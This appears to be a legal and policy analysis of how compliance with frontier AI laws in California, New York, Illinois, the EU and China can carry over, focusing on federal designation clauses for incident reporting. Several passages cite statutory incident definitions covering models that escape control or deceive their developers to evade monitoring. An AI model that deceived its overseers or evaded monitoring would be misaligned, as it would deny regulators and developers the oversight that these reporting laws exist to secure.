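# How compliance with one frontier AI law can count under another: equivalence and mutual recognition in the United States, the EU and China

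## The laws to be linked and the ways compliance can carry over

Frontier AI laws place safety, disclosure and reporting duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. California enacted the first such statute in the United States in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union regulates many of the same companies under its AI Act, and China requires providers of many public AI services to submit them to its internet regulator. A developer that sells worldwide can fall under all five regimes. Many of the requirements are similar, at least outside China. Developers must describe in writing what could go wrong with a model, take measures to prevent it, and promptly report it if it happens anyway. Whether work done for one regulator counts with another depends on what each law allows its regulator to accept.

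### The five regimes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties and must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Frontier developers must publish a transparency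 report for every new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law has applied since January 1, 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes.

New York's governor signed a first version of the state's law in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's main definitions almost word for word. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York also adds a registration duty, under which a large frontier developer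 may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts.

Illinois came third, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the law's main novelty as a yearly audit by an independent third party. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

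The EU AI Act's top tier, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, starts at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission's AI Office can designate smaller models as well. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists four duties for this tier: model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now get access to models for evaluation and, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI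 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Because the Act states its duties broadly, a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the detail, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and set no computing threshold. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and complete a filing (bei'an) with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

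| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Regulator | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general enforces | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California, but incident reports in 72 hours; disclosure statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | January 1, 2027 |
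| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | As New York, plus yearly independent audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general enforces | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, top tier | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk from 10^25 operations, or designated | Evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
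| China, generative AI filing | Providers of public services able to shape opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment, filing | Cyberspace Administration of China | August 15, 2023 |

### Four devices for carrying compliance over

Suppose a developer writes a risk report on a new model for regulator A, then sends it to regulator B, whose law also requires one. B might treat its own requirement as met, presume that the report is sound, accept an audit already done in A's country, or just read the report and reach its own conclusion.

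The first of these is deemed compliance, which has the strongest legal effect. If the developer has met A's rule, B's law treats it as having met B's. The developer does not have to file a second report, and B does not assess the first one against its own criteria. The decision is always B's. Its regulator can make it by designation, a formal act naming an outside law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for its own rule. Its government can make it by an equivalence decision, a finding that another government's rules achieve comparable results. Whoever makes the decision can revoke it, and A has no say. All three state laws provide for designation, but only of federal rules, and in California and New York only for incident reporting. A developer that opts for the designated federal standard and then falls short of it has violated state law.

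One Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have gone much further. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have shielded developers from liability for mass harm if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could have met that condition by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework would have satisfied the whole Act. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) is a committee referral on February 18. SB 315, which Illinois did enact, has no clause that refers to the law of another country or state.

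Under the EU's presumption of conformity, anyone who follows a harmonised standard is assumed to meet the legal duties it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. If B worked this way, the developer would still owe B a report, but it would avoid most of the argument over whether its method was adequate, because B would have to show that it wasn't. A's opinion of the report would not matter. A report written for A would help in B only if it followed a standard that B recognises. The Commission decides which standards carry the presumption by publishing their references in the EU's Official Journal, and it can withdraw a reference later. B could also rebut the presumption in a single case without withdrawing the standard's reference. Providers may use the Code of Practice to demonstrate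 compliance, but it has a lesser status because it is not a harmonised standard.

Mutual recognition of conformity assessment needs two governments. Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether a requirement is met, and under such an agreement each side accepts results from approved bodies on the other's territory. An auditor in A's country would check the risk report against B's requirements, and B would accept the result. That spares the developer a second audit. It does not spare the developer B's rules, because the report must still contain everything B's law asks for. Either government can leave the agreement on the terms it sets. (Some agreements go further and accept the other side's rules themselves, which comes close to deemed compliance.)

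Frontier AI laws so far require few outside assessments that another jurisdiction could recognise. Of the three states, only Illinois will require an audit, and not before 2028. California and New York require developers only to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. The AI Act does not require outside evaluation either. The Code does, but CSIS points to exceptions for models similar to one already considered safe and for providers that cannot find qualified evaluators.

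Evidence reuse has the weakest legal effect and is the easiest to arrange. The developer sends A's report to B, and B judges it as it would any other document. No government has to approve this in advance, so there is no approval to withdraw, and B may accept one year's report and reject the next. The developer avoids testing and drafting twice, which may be most of the cost for a large model, but it gains no legal protection.

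The state laws already make some reuse easy, because each lets a developer include its transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card that companies publish to describe a new model's technical details. One system card can therefore serve in all three states, provided its risk summaries are in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the published version, which may leave too little detail for a regulator elsewhere. However, they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so they could send that regulator a fuller copy.

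### Preemption and harmonisation

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can also save the developer from writing a second report, but it does so by removing B's requirement. No one has compared A's rule with B's and found it good enough, and A's rule may be weaker or may not exist. Under designation, B's law stays in force. California's regulator must revoke a designation once the federal rule no longer meets the statutory test, and the state's own requirement then applies again. After preemption, the state has no requirement of its own to return to. Either outcome is possible in the United States. CSIS reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, that pairs federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development.

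The three state laws are an example of harmonisation, which makes rules alike without making compliance with one count under another. New York's legislature first passed a bill quite different from California's law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it covered companies spending over $100 million a year on computing, banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The governor's amendments dropped the ban, cut the penalties by 90%, and adopted California's revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois then adopted a definition of catastrophic risk that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two.

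But reporting an incident to California does not satisfy any duty in New York or Illinois. Each of the three statutes has a clause making its duties cumulative with those under other law, so complying with one does not relieve a developer of its duties under another. In the running example, the developer must still report to B on B's timetable, even though the report matches the one A received almost line for line, and B may find it inadequate.

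Similar rules make later recognition easier. The state laws accept a federal standard for incident reporting only if it is "substantially equivalent" to their own or stricter, and a regulator can more easily conclude that it is when both rules use the same terms. SB 53 helps keep terms similar by directing California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions each year and align them with any federal definition, as far as the law's purposes allow.

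### Agreement on method, disagreement on scope

The CSIS comparison by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta is the most useful evidence so far on how close the regimes are to the point where one could recognise another. It compares nine frameworks: six state bills, including the three that are in force or soon will be; the safety chapter of the EU Code; the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at Seoul in 2024; and a proposal from the AI company Anthropic. It finds much more agreement on how to govern a model than on what to govern. Four measures recur throughout: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS attributes the similarity more to shared authorship than to imitation of the EU. The same few companies, academics and civil society groups worked on most of these texts between 2023 and 2025.

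Some of the nine documents are pledges or failed bills, so the agreement is partly among documents that bind nobody. None of the nine is Chinese, so the finding cannot be extended to filing.

The laws differ in which companies have duties, which models are covered, which risks a developer must examine and how much harm triggers a duty. These differences matter more for recognition than the similarities do. A shared method makes the structure of A's report familiar to B, but B still has to decide whether the report covers what its own law exists to protect, and the laws differ widely on that.

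Suppose A is California and B is the AI Office. For many models there will be no Californian report to send. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. The AI Act's top tier covers all of them, but the state laws cover only the three above 10^26. Where a Californian report exists, it must cover weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and loss of control. The EU Code adds societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so even a competent Californian report would be incomplete for the AI Office.

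Sent the other way, the report fits better, since an assessment made for the wider regime should cover most of what the narrower one wants. Incident reporting is less tidy. Under the state laws, a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert monitoring can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is hurt, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU's serious incidents, as CSIS lists them, all involve some actual harm, disruption or breach. Deadlines clash too. If a model escapes control and someone dies, the Code allows ten days for the report. That would be in time for California's ordinary deadline and a week late for New York and Illinois. (CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day period, but the enrolled Act says 72 hours.)

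Recognition therefore looks more feasible for individual duties than for whole laws, and more feasible when compliance with the broader law counts under the narrower one than the reverse. Unilateral recognition can work in only one direction. California could in principle accept a European risk assessment while the EU continued to refuse a Californian one, although SB 53 currently lets the state designate only federal rules. Mutual recognition would require each side's rules to be an adequate substitute for the other's.

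## How a federal standard can replace incident reporting in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois each let a developer meet at least part of the state's law by following a federal standard. California wrote its clause first, and the other two states kept its structure but changed some terms. Those changes affect how much work a developer saves and whether the state still finds out about an incident.

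### California's clause, step by step

The clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code. The same section requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The clause offers another way to meet these duties.

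OES must first adopt regulations designating one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents. It can decline to do so even when a suitable document exists. To qualify, a document must have standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

The California Legislature did not define "substantially equivalent". The comparison clearly includes deadlines, but it also has to include the kinds of incident that a developer must report. California lists four:

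- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

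A federal rule limited to incidents in which someone is hurt would miss the last of these, and OES would have to decide whether covering the others was close enough. A general federal rule on data breaches could fail the condition about purpose, even if it set a very short deadline, because its purpose is to protect personal records.

Designation has no effect on a developer until it declares to OES that it wants to use the federal standard. From then on, California treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. If the standard requires an initial report and a follow-up, and the developer sends only the initial report, it is not treated as compliant for the missing follow-up. Failing to meet the federal standard is also itself a violation of California law.

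The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or OES revokes the designation. OES must revoke the designation if a change to the federal document, such as a longer deadline, means the document no longer meets the conditions.

### What changes for a developer that opts in

Because OES can designate guidance as well as law, a voluntary federal document can become binding. Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance that developers should report incidents within 72 hours. The agency cannot punish a company for ignoring it. But if OES designates the guidance and a developer opts in, missing the deadline violates California law. A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident as required can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the attorney general can seek.

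Deleting the logs early would also be a violation, but it may not carry a penalty. SB 53 penalizes failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. Deleting logs does not clearly fit any of these. The civil penalty also applies only to large frontier developers, even though smaller ones have the same duty to report incidents and can opt in to the same federal standard.

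The developer consents to be bound by the federal standard and can withdraw. SB 53 sets no notice period or minimum term. Withdrawing after a missed deadline probably would not erase the violation, since the federal standard still bound the developer at the time. SB 53 also leaves open whether a designation covers later revisions of the federal document. If it does, a federal agency could tighten the developer's duties under California law by tightening its own guidance, unless the developer withdrew in time.

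The main drawback for California is that OES may stop receiving incident reports. A federal standard can qualify without requiring developers to report to the state, and a developer that opts in has no duty to send OES a copy. From January 1, 2027, OES must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed. That report would omit incidents reported only to a federal agency, unless the agency passed them on to OES. SB 53 lets OES and the attorney general send incident reports to the federal government but does not entitle them to receive any.

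Duties in other sections continue, including publishing a framework and transparency reports. Even if a large developer no longer sends OES incident reports, section 22757.12 still requires it to send OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

Opting in could also lead a developer to breach its own framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the framework commits the developer to report to OES within 15 days, reporting only to a federal agency would break that commitment, which is a separate violation. The developer would need to revise the framework first. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

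### New York requires copies

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), part of the state's General Business Law, sets out almost the same steps. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may designate a federal document by regulation, on the same two conditions. The developer declares that it intends to follow the federal standard, and breaching that standard is then a violation of New York law. The office must revoke the designation if the document no longer meets the conditions.

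New York's main addition is that developers using a federal standard must send the office a copy of each incident report the standard requires, at the same time as they send it to federal authorities. They don't have to write a separate report for New York. A large developer that doesn't send the copy could face a penalty for failing to transmit a required document. The New York State Senate set the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

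Copies close most of the information gap in California's clause, but the duty to send them covers only reports that the federal standard requires. If the federal definition of an incident were slightly narrower than New York's, the office would receive nothing about incidents that met only New York's definition. It would have to weigh that gap before finding the two standards substantially equivalent.

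New York also worded the exemption more narrowly. California treats the developer as complying with its whole section on incident reporting. New York's incident-reporting section also contains the duty to send summaries of internal-use risk, so copying California's wording could have removed that duty too. New York instead refers only to subdivision three, which contains the 72-hour deadline for ordinary incidents and the 24-hour deadline for emergencies. As in California, the developer must still send the summaries.

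### Illinois also requires audits

Illinois makes it much harder for a federal document to qualify, though its procedure for designating one is more generous. The state's emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general, "shall designate" one or more federal documents, which it does on its website without needing to adopt a regulation. To qualify, the federal standard must match the state's rules on incident reporting. It must also aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act", and require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. As in California, it need not require reports to the state.

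Law firms' descriptions of this clause could lead a developer to different conclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine and Wilson Sonsini treat the audit requirement as a further condition that every federal standard must meet. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes compliance with a federal regime as satisfying the "corresponding requirements" of the Act. A reader could take this to mean that the conditions apply to each duty separately, so that a federal reporting rule could replace Illinois's reporting duty and leave the audit duty in place.

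Under the Illinois statute, a federal document must meet "all of the following conditions", which include an audit requirement. A federal reporting rule without one therefore cannot replace anything in Illinois, even incident reporting. Morrison Foerster agrees that any qualifying regime must include audits, and its phrase about corresponding requirements describes what happens after a federal document has qualified.

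Two federal rules probably could not qualify jointly. The conditions refer to "the law, regulation, or guidance document" in the singular, which suggests that a single document must meet them all. On that reading, a reporting rule from one federal agency and an audit rule from another would each fail. The state agency may designate "one or more" documents, so a developer could argue that it should read them together, but the wording gives that argument little support.

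Illinois requires more of a federal standard than of its own law in two ways. First, the federal audit must cover both the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. The state's own audit checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, on frameworks and transparency, but the reporting duty is in Section 15. Second, the clause takes effect in January 2027, a year before Illinois's own audits begin, and the federal standard must include an audit even during that year.

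The audit condition also makes voluntary guidance unlikely to qualify in Illinois. Guidance can "state" a standard for incident reporting, which is enough for that part of the test in all three states. But the Illinois clause also needs a document that "requires" audits, and guidance that only recommends them would not meet that condition. California and New York have no such condition because neither requires audits itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, an earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns.

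If a federal document qualifies, the developer could gain more in Illinois than elsewhere, because the state would treat it as complying with "this Act", "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. On a literal reading, a developer that met the federal standard in full would have complied with the entire Act, including its whistleblower protections and its duty to file a disclosure statement, even if the federal standard covered neither. Morrison Foerster reads the provision more narrowly, as giving credit only for state duties that have a federal counterpart. That reading is more plausible, since lawmakers who demanded a federal equivalent for audits are unlikely to have waived whistleblower protections without one, but the wording leaves room for dispute. New York avoided the problem by naming the one subdivision that a federal standard can replace.

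Illinois's law is also less clear about when a developer's protection ends. In California and New York, it ends when the regulator revokes the designation. In Illinois, the agency must post updated guidance on its website if a federal document no longer qualifies, but the only ending the clause mentions is the developer's own withdrawal. The agency could reasonably argue that a document it has removed from the list is no longer "designated", though a developer that had relied on the document might disagree.

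| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Optional, by regulation | Optional, by regulation | Mandatory if a document qualifies, on the agency's website |
| What the federal standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, approach to catastrophic risk, independent audits |
| What it can replace | The incident-reporting section | The 72-hour and 24-hour reporting duties | The Act, "to the extent" the developer meets the standard |
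| Copies of federal reports to the state | Not required | Required at the same time | Not required |
| If the standard no longer qualifies | Regulator must revoke | Regulator must revoke | Agency must update its guidance |

In all three states, the developer must formally opt in to using the federal standard. In Illinois, a developer that met an equivalent federal law would still have to file incident reports with the state until the agency had listed that law and the developer had declared its intent to use it. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) omits these two steps when it describes compliance with an equivalent federal law as satisfying Illinois law "automatically".

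### Testing a 15-day rule and a 72-hour rule

The clauses can treat the same federal rule differently, as the ordinary reporting deadline shows. Section 15(c) of the Illinois Act as signed sets the deadline at 72 hours from reasonable belief, not the 15 days given in the CSIS comparison. Law firms' summaries also give 72 hours, including Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

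Suppose a federal agency requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The rule uses the states' definition of these incidents, is meant to reduce catastrophic risk, and has a 24-hour deadline for emergencies. It does not require audits.

California could designate this rule because it matches the state's own. Without the emergency deadline, the rule would be doubtful even in California, since that deadline is part of the section that OES must compare it with. New York almost certainly could not designate the rule, because the federal deadline would be five times as long as the state's ordinary deadline of 72 hours. New York's lawmakers took most of their text from California but deliberately shortened this deadline, so it would be hard to call the longer one substantially equivalent. Illinois would have to reject the rule because of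 both the deadline and the missing audits.

Opting in would save the developer very little work. It would still have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, so it would already have written most of the federal report by the time that report was due. It would only avoid sending a similar document to California.

Suppose the federal deadline is 72 hours from reasonable belief, and everything else stays the same. California could designate the rule because it is stricter than the state's own. New York could too, because its deadline is the same. Illinois still could not, because the rule would meet the state's standard for incident reporting but not for audits. The developer would therefore have to send Illinois a separate report on the same incident by the same deadline.

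A federal rule would also be weaker than Illinois's if its 72 hours started only when the developer finished investigating and confirmed the incident, which could be days after it first had good reason to believe that one had occurred. New York's law is less clear, because it counts the 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The office would have to decide which of these starting points a federal rule needs to match.

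A stricter federal rule can leave a developer worse off in California. Suppose a developer has opted in to the federal 72-hour rule in California and New York. At noon on March 1, it learns that someone has stolen a model's weights and used them to cause deaths, and it reports this to the federal agency on March 6. The federal deadline passed at noon on March 4, so the developer has violated the law in both states. Had it not opted in, it could have reported to California as late as March 16. A March 6 report would still have missed New York's and Illinois's own deadlines.

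Losing California's extra 12 days would matter little to most developers, because a company that must meet a 72-hour deadline for New York and Illinois has little use for them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that the three laws effectively cover every major frontier developer in the world, because the companies' models are available to users in those states. Developers may worry more that one late report could bring action from several governments.

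To replace incident reporting in all three states, the federal rule would also need to require independent audits and address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to Illinois's. Latham & Watkins suggest that a federal framework with incident reporting, risk assessment and audits could meet the Illinois test, though such a framework would look much like the Illinois Act.

### Only federal documents count, and no state appears to have designated one

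None of the three clauses lets a developer meet its reporting duty by complying with another state's law or a foreign law. From January 1, 2027, a developer with a reportable incident may therefore have to notify the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new office in New York, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.

New York's office has discretion to share incident reports with other governmental entities, which seem to include regulators in other states. That could help another state learn of an incident sooner, but the developer would still have to file a separate report there.

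SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have accepted EU safety requirements, would also have let a developer qualify through an agreement with a federal agency. The enacted clause does not include that option.

No state appears to have designated a federal document by December 2026. California is the only one where a designation could already have taken effect. In May 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page linked to a portal for submitting critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use risk. The page listed no designated federal standard and no way for developers to declare that they would use one. In July, Crowell & Moring thought federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term, and the Federal Communications Commission had not acted on an order to consider a federal reporting standard. These sources do not rule out a designation in the autumn.

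The clauses in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, so a designation before then could not help a developer in either state. Illinois's agency will then have a duty to designate, but no deadline. It cannot designate a document that fails the conditions, so this duty may have no practical effect for some time. Thompson Coburn similarly notes that the clause depends on federal policy catching up with the state's.

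### What the states could lose

The strongest argument against these clauses is that they could undermine California's own purpose in requiring reports. The legislature found timely incident reporting "essential" for public authorities to learn of risks promptly and respond to them. The Assembly committee likewise said the purpose was to make sure someone tracks and addresses severe events in time. But a developer using a designated federal standard could comply fully with the law while California's emergency office learned nothing about an incident in the state.

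A state would also lose some control, because a federal agency would decide which reports to investigate and how quickly. The state's attorney general could still sue a developer for breaching the federal standard, but in California or Illinois the attorney general might not know that a breach had occurred. He or she would need to see a report, or hear from a federal official or a whistleblower, to find out whether it was late or incomplete.

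Supporters can reply that the clauses contain safeguards. California and New York don't have to designate a federal standard. If they do, it must be substantially equivalent to their own or stricter, and they must revoke the designation if it no longer meets that test. The federal standard also becomes enforceable under state law, so the state has a remedy even when the federal document is only guidance. Supporters can also point out that a company would not have to prepare several versions of the same report while it is still trying to contain an incident.

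This reply answers the worry about control better than the worry about information, but it is incomplete even on control. The test compares what the federal standard requires, not how well it is enforced. A strict federal rule could still qualify if the responsible agency ignored it, and the duty to revoke would not apply as long as the text stayed the same. California's clause offers no protection on information, because it allows a federal standard to qualify even if the state receives nothing. A lack of reports would therefore not oblige OES to revoke.

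New York's requirement for copies is an easy solution because a developer only has to send a finished report to one more address. California could add the same requirement by amending its law. Without an amendment, OES could still use its discretion to refuse to designate a federal standard until the federal agency agreed to share the reports.

Illinois would have less room to bargain, because its agency must designate a document that qualifies. It could also lose more information than California. If meeting the federal counterparts of its other duties also counts as compliance, a developer might stop sending the state its audit reports and summaries of internal-use risk as well as its incident reports. The strict conditions make this unlikely soon, but they do not guarantee that Illinois would see the federal versions of these documents.

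## Which federal rules could qualify, and how preemption differs

No federal rule in force seems able to replace incident reporting in any of the three states. The closest candidates either address the right risks without requiring incident reports, or require reports about something else. Two proposals in the House of Representatives would require incident reports about the right risks, but they would also override the state laws, leaving no enforceable state reporting rule for a federal standard to replace.

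### Testing before release

In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the order sets up a voluntary framework in which certain frontier developers share models with the federal government before public release. The government then assesses the models for national security and cybersecurity risks.

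The framework could probably meet the states' condition about purpose, because such tests help detect catastrophic risk. California and New York could also designate it even though it is voluntary, since both can designate guidance. But sharing a model before release is different from reporting incidents afterwards. Without a standard for incident reports, California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) would have nothing to compare with the state's 15-day rule.

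The testing agreements of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, have the same weakness. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The state clauses also accept only a "law, regulation, or guidance document", and an agreement with one company is none of these. CAISI may have less capacity for this work now. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes CAISI as sidelined and under-resourced, and mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

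Even without action by Congress, a federal agency could publish guidance on incident reporting that matches California's and New York's deadlines and definitions, and the two states could then designate it.

### A possible FCC standard

The December 2025 executive order on a national AI policy framework told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. As Crowell & Moring noted, the FCC had not acted by July 2026, so there is no rule text to assess.

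A general disclosure standard could easily fail to qualify, because it might require companies to publish facts about their models but not to report incidents, or it might aim to protect consumers rather than prevent catastrophic harm. The FCC's authority is also doubtful, because Congress created it to regulate communications. If a court held that the FCC could not override state law, a state could still designate a similar standard published as guidance, since a state can accept a federal document that has no power to displace its law.

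### CIRCIA and its exception for similar reports

Unlike the testing framework, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires incident reports on a short deadline, but for a different purpose. Covered companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology must report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026.

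CIRCIA is a poor match for the state laws, whatever form its final rule takes. The theft of a model's weights could be a cyber incident, but a model could deceive its developer to avoid monitoring without any intrusion. Some frontier developers might also fall outside CIRCIA. The law is meant to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, a concern that only partly overlaps with catastrophic risk from AI.

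CIRCIA is more useful as a model for how one report can serve two agencies. A company does not have to report to CISA if it must already report substantially similar information to another federal agency within a substantially similar time. This exception applies only if CISA has an agreement with the other agency and a working mechanism for sharing the reports. If a bank's regulator requires the same information on nearly the same timetable but has no such arrangement with CISA, the bank must report to both.

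California's clause has no equivalent of that last condition. New York requires the developer to send a copy, whereas CIRCIA leaves the sharing to the two agencies. CIRCIA's approach is easier for the company, but the company can't use the exception until the agencies have signed an agreement. The exception covers only reports to other federal agencies, so a report to California would not satisfy CISA.

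### A draft that matched California, then a bill that matched New York

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have produced the two federal proposals closest to the state laws. They released the first, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft in June 2026. Frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. Large developers would also need audits by licensed private verifiers.

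The draft has the same deadlines as California's law but defines an incident differently. The Future of Privacy Forum found the draft's definition broader in one respect, because an event could count without causing actual harm, and narrower in another, because it left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls. OES would have had to decide whether extra reports of events that caused no harm made up for the lack of reports about deceptive models. New York and Illinois could hardly have accepted the draft's deadline, which is longer than theirs.

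The second proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, followed in July. It fixes both problems. A developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, and the definition of an incident again includes deception. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, whereas the state laws require death or injury in both cases. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

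California and New York could designate reporting rules like these with little difficulty if their own laws were still in force. The bill's wording might need attention, because it sets the 72-hour duty "except as provided in" the paragraph on emergencies, which requires a report to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Read literally, this could mean that the Under Secretary never receives reports of the most urgent incidents.

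Illinois is a harder case. The bill requires a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers and bans financial ties much as Illinois does. But the auditor checks whether a company has followed its published safety framework, which must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents. The duty to report incidents is in a separate part of the bill. Illinois wants the federal audit to cover incident reporting itself, so its agency could decide that the bill doesn't qualify.

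The bill also defines a large developer differently. The states use annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act requires revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over the previous 36 months. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. There may be no company like this that has trained a frontier model, but the agency would have to decide whether the gap mattered.

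| Federal instrument | Incident reports | Compared with the state rules | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 testing framework | None | No reporting standard to compare | National security and cybersecurity tests | Voluntary |
| CAISI agreements | No general standard | Not a law, regulation or guidance document | Model testing | Agreements with individual companies |
| FCC standard | Unknown | Unknown | AI reporting and disclosure | No action by July 2026 |
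| CIRCIA | 72 hours, cyber incidents only | Too narrow | Protecting critical infrastructure | Enacted 2022; duties depend on a final rule |
| Great American AI Act | 15 days | Possible in California only | Catastrophic risk, among many subjects | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Strong match in California and New York; uncertain in Illinois | Catastrophic risk | Introduced July 2026; sponsor revising it in November |

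### Section 9 would leave little to designate

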